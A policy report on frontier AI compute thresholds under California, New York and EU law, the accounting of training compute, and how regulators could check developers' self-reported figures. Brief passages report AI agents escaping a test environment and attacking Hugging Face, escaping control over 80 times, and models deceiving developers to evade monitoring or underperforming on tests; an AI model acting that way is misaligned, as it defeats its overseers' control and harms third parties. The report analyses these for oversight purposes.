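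Kwon and Casper expect registration to help officials identify developers, though not the systems those developers run internally. A developer still decides for itself whether to file. Registration has an advantage over California's approach because a company's absence from the list is visible. An official who suspects that the company has a large model can ask why it hasn't registered.

New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers by their compute. The amendments replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can seek these penalties for false statements as well as missing reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE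 Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

A company with more than $500 million in revenue would find it hard to hide that, because investors, accountants and tax authorities check revenue. But the revenue threshold matters only for companies that have trained a frontier model, so a company above it could still gain an exemption by understating its compute. New York also exempts some academic work and limits the law to activities within the state, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A company could therefore dispute where it developed a model as well as the model's size.

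The Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, may be able to fill some of these gaps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, and MultiState notes that the department may consider additional reporting requirements. It could presumably ask for a compute figure, but an earlier plan to make developers hire outside auditors was dropped from the final law.

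### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. As of late November 2026, no federal statute had done so. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some of those laws as pre-empted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a privacy group disputes that the president or the agency can override state AI laws.

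The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, is the bill most likely to change the current rules. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These three areas make up most of what California and New York require.

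In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version with what she calls "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more than it does, so New York's register might survive. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

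Both states let developers follow some federal rules instead of state rules when reporting incidents. In California, a developer can declare that it will follow a federal rule approved by the Office of Emergency Services, and breaking that rule then counts as a violation of SB 53. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk. This would spare companies from reporting the same incident several times, but it does not help officials find a developer that has declared nothing.

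### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and gives the regulator more say over exemptions. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

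A provider above the threshold can argue in its notification to the European Commission that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, so claiming this exemption draws its attention to the model. A provider that wanted to avoid attention would instead estimate its compute at below 10^25 floating-point operations, where it need not notify anyone.

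That may not be enough, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It can consider other factors, such as how well the model performs and how many people use it. A false compute figure would do little to help a provider whose model was obviously among the most capable on the market.

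The Act also requires most providers of general-purpose models to record training compute in their technical documentation, which the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can ask to see. Free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from this requirement. An open-source provider that judges its own model to be below 10^25 FLOP therefore does not have to file the notification or prepare the documentation.

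Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far above the $1 million that California can seek for a violation. The larger fine could deter a false report even if the chance of detection were much smaller.

Kwon and Casper also see gaps in the European rules. A provider must reassess a systemic-risk model when its capabilities change materially, but the provider decides which changes are material. A model on the market requires its own detailed report, while models used only internally are documented mainly in the provider's general safety framework.

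### Europe's first requests for information

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites an official who said just before that date that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The European Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

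Teams of this size could not inspect thousands of firms, but very few companies train the largest models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on those few. This would make good use of the staff but leave less time to look for a provider that had wrongly classified itself as below the threshold.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An article on the legal website Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler represents model providers and places the requests three weeks after the new powers began, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

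Providers of general-purpose models seem to have to answer the requests, even though these were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq reports that ignoring one can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes a similar rule for simple requests about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but requests to providers of general-purpose models fall under a different article of the AI Act.

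Some of the requests concerned safety, including outside evaluations, security and monitoring after release. The European Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

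These companies were easier to find than a developer that conceals its compute, because the summaries have to be public and officials could check which known models had none. Some of these companies may not have been in violation, since providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office requests information before it opens any formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. Mätzler writes that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, so a provider that never did the calculation will have a harder time excusing the omission.

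### Providers that exempt themselves from "high-risk" rules

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists among these uses software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers' credit or decides who gets into a course. A provider may conclude that a product used in one of these areas is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task. This exemption might cover software that converts CVs into a common format for a recruiter to read, but it is not available for products that build profiles of individual people.

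The provider itself decides whether its product qualifies for this exemption and must write down its reasons. The original Act also required the provider to enter the product in a public EU database. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified the product to avoid the rules, the provider faces a fine for the misclassification itself.

The database would give regulators a list of the providers that had claimed the exemption. An inspector could pick out those with recruitment products and ask them to explain each claim. Without the list, the inspector could not tell a provider that had considered the rules and exempted itself from one that had never read them.

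In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to reduce paperwork. Member states' governments wanted to keep the registration, and it seems to have survived the negotiations. The amended law postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how often providers will exempt themselves or how often those exemptions will be correct.

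### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has let employers make a similar decision since July 2023, and outsiders have checked the results. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit each year, post the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The law does not bar employers from using a tool that does badly in the audit.

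The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and experience 25%, the law applies. If the employer swaps the first two weights, it can use the same software on the same applicants without an audit. Applicants cannot see the weights, and an employer that has never set any can describe its process in whichever way suits it.

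For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers during the law's first months. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have given its score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have emailed their notices or put the audit on an obscure page. Some may also have been waiting for an auditor, been unaware of the law, or decided not to post a completed audit.

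The investigators could not tell these employers apart, so they could not calculate a rate of non-compliance. The 18 posted audits would mean that half of the covered employers complied if 36 of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, but only a tenth if 180 did. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider cannot treat a missing report as a violation because only the regulated party knows whether it owed one. Under SB 53, the public likewise cannot tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has broken the law.

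Nearly all the audits that employers posted reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selected 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio would be 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 warrants investigation. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them and therefore posted no audit.

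Employers with low ratios would have had good reason not to publish their audits. The law's penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio would be evidence for it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, which gave it no power to look for violations itself. Rejected applicants would rarely know enough to complain, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints as of its publication.

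In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department.

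The department reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 are not proven violations, but the difference suggests that the department's reviews were too superficial to support its low count. Because both reviews started from posted audits, neither covered employers that had posted nothing.

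The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. An official can learn much more about a tool's weight in a decision by watching a recruiter use it than by reading an audit. Demonstrations could also help with employers that have disclosed nothing, if the department visits them.

### Accusations against AI developers

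No regulator or court appears to have established that an AI developer misreported its training compute. The accusations so far concern safety information, and they are against a company that could not plausibly claim the rules don't apply to it, because its models are so prominent.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report based on a *Fortune* story. OpenAI had published a framework in May in which it promised to rate each new model on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project said it could find no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

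OpenAI denies breaking the law and says it publishes its results in the documents that accompany each model. It had assessed these models under a different internal framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate category for loss of control. No authority has ruled on the dispute. The watchdog didn't need inside information to make its accusation, because SB 53 requires the framework to be public and anyone can compare the promise with what OpenAI published later.

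In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had said in October that it would provide information about the incident, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

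The suit makes its two claims under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the older laws cover conduct that SB 53 does not, and the state can also ask the court to order the defendants to make changes and give up profits.

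The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to state officials that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in testing. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm on a catastrophic scale, such as more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, an incident is reportable only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge that risk, so an incident can go unreported without anyone outside the company assessing it.

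No one has proven that a developer misreported its training compute, but this is weak evidence that developers report it honestly, because regulators have had little chance to catch a false figure. SB 53 does not require developers to report their compute, the RAISE Act has yet to take effect, and the European Commission has been able to punish false figures only since August 2026. A developer accused of understating its compute could also argue that the disputed operations did not count toward the total.

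## What counts as training compute, and who decides

A developer can stay below a compute threshold without reporting anything false if the rule leaves out some of the compute it uses. Suppose a developer uses 9×10^25 FLOP for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It uses another 1.5×10^25 FLOP for later training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. It also uses 1.5×10^25 FLOP to run a model that writes training text, known as synthetic data.

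| Work that the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.9×10^26 | No |
| Pre-training and later training | 1.05×10^26 | Yes |
| Pre-training, later training and synthetic data | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |

If the rule counts only pre-training, a report of 9×10^25 is true and the developer is exempt, but the same report is false under either broader rule. The same problem arises at the EU's threshold of 10^25 if every figure is divided by ten.

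The choice of rule mattered less when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. At those shares, a developer that used 9×10^25 FLOP for pre-training would have used at most 10^25 for everything else, so its total would not have passed 10^26. In the example above, pre-training is only 75% of the broadest total. Developers now rely more on synthetic data, training models to reason, and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs.

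### The European Commission's rules

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The developer in the example would therefore count 1.2×10^26.

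If the same developer published its synthetic data, it could leave out the 1.5×10^25 and count 1.05×10^26. The European Commission allows this because published synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Providers can also leave out:

- tests that only diagnose the model and do not improve it
- experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them
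- the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use for distillation
- calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

The distillation exemption can exclude a large amount of compute. Suppose a company uses 5×10^26 FLOP to train a parent model, 10^25 to have it generate training text, and 4×10^25 to train a smaller model on that text. If the text stays private, the smaller model's total is 5×10^25 FLOP, a tenth of what was used to train the parent. If the company instead built the smaller model partly from the parent's parameters, it would have to add the parent's 5×10^26, even though the two versions of the smaller model might perform about equally well.

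A provider must make its first estimate before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total, even after release, because the European Commission treats later versions that the provider builds from the same pre-training run as the same model. A provider that released a model at 9×10^24 and later used 1.5×10^24 on updates would exceed the EU threshold.

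Providers may choose how to estimate total training compute. In one of the European Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips achieved half that speed gives about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. If the provider assumed 35% of peak speed instead, its estimate would be 30% lower.

The other method, which multiplies parameters by training tokens and by six, can give a different answer for the same run. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole prediction step adds about two operations per parameter for each token, so the chips perform about eight operations instead of the six in the formula. A run that comes to 9×10^25 operations by the formula would take 1.2×10^26 on the chips. The lower figure is correct under the guidelines,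 but a provider that works from chip records has to know how much to subtract.

The permitted 30% error is about as large as the difference between the totals that the accounting rules produce. But the estimate must reflect the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. A provider that knows its total is 1.2×10^25 therefore cannot subtract 30% and report the result.

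The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and can revise them as technology changes. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Commission's first formal requests to providers and mentions none about how a provider counted its compute.

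### California and the industry's method

According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. The developer in the example would therefore have used at least 1.05×10^26 operations and could not claim to be exempt.

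The definition does not name synthetic data. Suppose the developer had spent 8×10^25 on pre-training, with the other figures unchanged. Its total would be 9.5×10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.1×10^26 with it. The developer would have to decide whether generating the data was part of "the original training run", and would have an obvious interest in deciding that it was not.

Nobody in California has a clear power to decide in advance what counts as training compute, since the attorney general lost the power to adjust who is covered. Late amendments also excluded all models below the compute threshold, as the California State Assembly's analysis notes, so the state, unlike the European Commission, cannot designate a dangerous model that falls below it. The developer decides first, and a court would review that decision only if the attorney general sued.

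The state's yearly recommendations on its definitions must reflect, among other things, "widely accepted national and international standards", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. An accounting method that most developers used might therefore influence the legal definition.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has proposed a method for counting training compute. Its *Issue Brief* recommends leaving out versions of a model that the developer abandoned, because the final model does not contain what they learned. It also recommends counting separately trained models separately, even if they work together in one product. A product that combined two models trained with 6×10^25 operations each would therefore stay below a threshold of 10^26, unless the developer had trained them further as a single model.

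| Type of computation | European Commission | California | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | No specific rule |
| Private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | Not named | No specific rule |
| Abandoned versions | Left out if only the staff learned from them | Not named | Left out |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Left out | Not named | Left out |
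| Permitted inaccuracy | 30% | None stated | Approximations below 5% in total |

Even the 5% allowance can change the result, because an approximation that lowered the example's 1.05×10^26 by 4.9% would put it just below the 10^26 threshold. The Frontier Model Forum intends the allowance for minor steps that are tedious to calculate, and a developer far from the threshold would gain nothing from it. Both methods count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its count by using less precise arithmetic.

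The Frontier Model Forum also proposes that developers report only the best variant of each underlying model every six months or so. It argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and reveal little more. This is reasonable if the variants differ mainly in tone or language. But the developer may decide which variant is "best", and a variant with a lower average score could still be the most capable at something dangerous, such as finding security flaws.

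### Building on someone else's model

Many companies modify an existing model instead of training their own. Under the EU guidelines, such a company generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission set the limit as a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

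If a company cannot reasonably find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the limit is a third of 10^25 for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a modification of this kind at Thomson Reuters, the news and information company. They started from Qwen3.5-397B, a model that anyone can download, and trained it for about three weeks on at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips. If every chip ran the whole time at 40% of a peak speed of about 2.25×10^15 operations per second, the training used roughly 6×10^23 FLOP.

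Whether that exceeds a third of the original depends on how many tokens Alibaba, the Chinese company behind Qwen, used to train its model. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so the formula uses the smaller number. If Alibaba trained on 30 trillion tokens, the original took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 10^24, well above the estimate for Thomson. If it trained on 15 trillion, a third is about 5×10^23, which is below the estimate. The modifier's legal category can therefore depend on a figure that only the original developer has.

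Chen and colleagues report that the modification raised the model's average score across their tests from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Many of the tests covered the legal and tax work they had trained the model to do, and its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Still, a modest amount of compute brought an openly available model close to a leading commercial one on these tests.

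California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit for modifications. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. For a model originally trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, the EU's limit would be 10^26 FLOP, more than three times as high.

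A limit based on cost needs accounting rules too. Chen and colleagues put the final training run for their larger model at under $450,000, but the whole development effort at about $40 million, including staff, experiments and experts' fees. On cost alone, the project would be below SB 1047's $10 million limit if only the final run counted, and above it if all development did. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the final training of its V3 model at about $5.6 million and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. Both disclosed what they had excluded, but people often repeat the final training figure as if it were the cost of building the model.

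### Whether to exempt safety work

A rule that counts safety training gives developers near the threshold a reason to do less of it. A developer at 9.8×10^25 FLOP could use only another 2×10^24 to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests before passing the 10^26 threshold. Exempting safety training would remove that problem but reward developers for describing ordinary training as safety work.

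The European Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, as long as they are purely diagnostic. Suppose a developer spends 4×10^24 FLOP generating attacks on its model, then trains the model to resist those that succeeded. The attacks are now private synthetic data, and the rule on discarded samples suggests that the developer should count all of them, including those that failed. But the developer decides how to describe the project in its records, and could accurately call most of it "red-teaming".

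Safety training is even harder to separate from other training. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions and match people's preferences, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that researchers regard instruction training as essential for bringing out a model's capabilities. A model that follows instructions well is both easier to keep within limits and more useful for almost any task, including harmful ones, so there is no way to determine what share of the compute went to safety.

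A regulator could instead exempt computation that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and produces no training data, and count everything else. An auditor could apply this test without judging the developer's motives. Developers near the threshold would still have some reason to skimp on safety training, but they could test their models as much as they liked.

### Proposals for correcting the count

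Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the count for techniques that produce a more capable model from the same training compute. They would treat such a model as if its developer had reached the same capabilities by ordinary training. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and thought it was unclear whether the order counted fine-tuning.

For fine-tuning, they recommend adding the compute to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose this level because fine-tuning improved performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4%. In the example, later training adds 1.5×10^25 to the original 9×10^25, or 16.7%, so it would count. But the rule would 
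create a second threshold within the count. If the developer had spent 1.3×10^25, or 14.4%, the official total would have been 9×10^25, although the real total was 1.03×10^26.

It would also miss some improvements. Pistillo and Villalobos show three families of models that performed better on tests after fine-tuning, which took less than 10% as much compute as the original training. Fine-tuning tends to help most on narrow tasks. A narrow improvement in summarising contracts may be harmless, but a regulator might care a great deal about one in designing pathogens.

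For distillation and other ways of reusing a model, they suggest allowing for compute savings of up to about tenfold. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP could then count as 2×10^26. Because tenfold is the upper end, a regulator that applied it to everyone would overstate the compute of many models. If distillation had saved a developer only threefold, the equivalent figure would be 6×10^25, below the threshold.

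Model expansion means training a small model and then enlarging it, instead of training the larger one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of training compute. If an expanded model took 6×10^25 FLOP, training it from scratch would have taken 7.5×10^25 FLOP at the low end of that range and 2.5×10^26 at the high end. A regulator could therefore place the model above or below 10^26 FLOP, depending on which estimate from this research it used.

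Their last correction concerns inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model can often give better answers when it works on them longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

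*Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold regime it reviewed counted training compute and none attached a duty to inference. One difficulty with counting inference compute is that the user often decides how long a model works. The same model might answer one customer in a second and spend a day on another's problem, so no single figure at the end of training describes both uses.

The EU's rule on synthetic data already counts some inference as training compute, because a model has to run to generate the data. Developers count the computation used to generate private text for training, but not the computation used to generate the same text for a customer. The European Commission gives no example of a developer that later trains on the best answers its model gave customers. Its general rule suggests that the computation should then count, possibly including the computation for answers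 the developer rejected.

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. They also leave out other techniques, such as software that lets a model use tools. Their figures are more useful as evidence that the compute count can miss large gains in capability than as a basis for a legal formula. The EU guidelines have since adopted part of the idea in a simpler form. Providers must include the compute used to train any existing parameters they reuse, such as those of a small model expanded into a larger one, but they do not have to multiply the total by a factor.

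Pistillo and Villalobos describe techniques that "could constitute" loopholes in the rules and give hypothetical cases of developers using them. They do not show that any developer chose one of these techniques to stay below a threshold.

### The case for a simpler count

Broad accounting rules can be expensive to follow and hard to interpret. The European Commission considers it infeasible to list everything that should count, because methods vary so much and change so quickly. A developer that buys private synthetic data may not know how much compute the supplier used. If a model learns from a second model that had learned from a third, someone has to decide how far back to count compute. A rule that covers only the developer's own training runs misses more compute, but honest developers are more likely to apply it in the same way.

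The burden will fall on more companies over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Ansari estimates that compute for the largest models doubles about every six months, while the legal thresholds stay fixed. A legislature could raise them, but a company with a model near the new threshold would face the same accounting questions.

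Counting compute precisely would be more useful if compute tracked risk closely. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. That is ten times the amount that normally indicates a general-purpose model, but the model is too narrow to be one. The California Legislature accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A developer could therefore follow the broadest accounting rule correctly and still be exempt despite having a dangerous model.

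An early draft of SB 1047 tried to address this by covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, however much compute it had used. That would have covered efficient models, but developers would have had to predict test results instead of counting operations. They might also have had a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. Lawmakers replaced this standard with one based on compute and cost.

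Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold only as a first filter for closer evaluation. A small error in the count then matters less, because a model at 1.05×10^26 is unlikely to be much more dangerous than one at 0.99×10^26. But a rule that leaves out a whole stage of development can cause a much larger error, and the evaluation that might reveal the danger would never take place. The argument for a simple count is therefore stronger if the count leaves out only minor calculations and abandoned experiments than if it leaves out reinforcement learning or distillation.

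Developers also have good commercial reasons to use less compute. Distilled models are cheaper to run, and a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token can answer faster. Chen and colleagues modified an existing model because training from scratch would have been wasteful and because they wanted their company to control its own model and data, reasons that would have applied without any threshold. Legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, warns that thresholds encourage developers to optimise models to fall below the limit without making the models safer. The finished model would look much the same whether the developer was avoiding the threshold or had only commercial reasons, so evidence of avoidance would have to come from elsewhere, such as planning documents showing that the developer changed a design because of the threshold.

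## Ways to check a declared compute figure

Even after a rule defines training compute, a regulator needs a way to check a developer's total. The European Commission can demand information from the developer. A regulator with weaker powers has to look for other evidence, such as cloud bills, chip sales, power use and staff testimony. Most published work on such evidence consists of feasibility studies and proposals. Ansari found that rules in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported compute, and sorted 20 hardware-level measures by how soon anyone could use them.

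### The basic calculation

An outsider who knows what hardware a developer used can apply the hardware method that the European Commission allows developers to use:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time.

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data from memory and each other.

Suppose a developer declares 9×10^25 FLOP, which is 10% below a threshold of 10^26. A regulator learns that the developer ran 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed at most

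30,000 × (9.89×10^14) × (8.64×10^6) = 2.56×10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's methods, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%.

| Utilisation | Estimated total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7×10^25 | No |
| 35% | 9.0×10^25 | No |
| 40% | 1.03×10^26 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.28×10^26 | Yes |

The declared figure is correct if the chips ran at 35% utilisation, but at 39% the true total passes the threshold. The regulator can only guess at utilisation, which the developer can measure, so this check cannot show that the declaration is false.

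The check works better further from the threshold. In 100 days, fewer than about 23,000 H100s would stay below 10^26 even at 50% utilisation, and more than about 39,000 would pass it even at 30%. If the developer used 60,000 chips over the same period but declared 9×10^25, its utilisation would have been below 18%, and the regulator could reasonably ask why. A low rate does not prove that the report is false, though. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an older guide, lists reported rates from 25% for GPT-3 up to 62%.

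The regulator also has to know whether all the chips worked on the same run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to use 20% of its own data centre's compute for training and the rest to serve users, when the whole facility is training one model. The declared total would then be a fifth of the true one, a much larger error than uncertainty about utilisation would normally cause.

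### Cloud providers' records

Developers that rent chips leave records with the cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the data that providers already collect. To bill customers, they record which chips each customer used and for how long, and the customer can hardly alter those records. The records give only an upper limit on the customer's training compute, because some of the chips may have been serving users or sitting idle.

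Providers can narrow the estimate by measuring how busy the chips were, how much power they drew and how much data passed between them. The result is still an upper limit, partly because the chips' counters include calculations repeated to save memory, which the European Commission excludes from the total.

To find out whether a customer was training a model, a provider could use software that sorts jobs by their patterns of power and network use. In one set of experiments, such software identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the jobs tested were more uniform than those a real provider would see, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the law requires customers to report. Software that misclassified 5% of the reportable runs and 5% of the other jobs would flag nine or ten of the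 reportable runs, along with about 50 other jobs. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who are trying to disguise their jobs.

Providers would also have to cooperate, because a customer that uses two of them may look small to each. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an early proposal for cloud reporting, called for such cooperation and for government reviews of the threshold.

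The biggest gap is in checking the developers that matter most. Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI companies run their own data centres, while others have close partnerships with large cloud companies. A company that supplies its own chips cannot provide an independent second report. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies its own computing, but one department would then be checking another. A partner that depends on the developer's business has a conflict of interest much like that of the auditors in Gujarat.

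US law may also limit what the government can make providers do. *Compute Monitoring*, a note in a Harvard law journal, argues that the government may require them to report objective measures, such as the processing power a customer used, but that forcing them to build a way around customers' encryption would violate the First Amendment. The basic calculation needs only the objective measures.

Executive Order 14110 would have required American providers to report foreign, but not domestic, customers that trained very large models. Since its revocation, proposals to make providers verify their customers' identities have had bipartisan support. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University in China used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.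 Amazon presumably had billing records, but no rule required it to send them to anyone.

### Estimates from published details

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute without help from the developer or its cloud provider. Epoch AI does this for a public database of notable models. It calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data where it can, and otherwise uses the hardware calculation.

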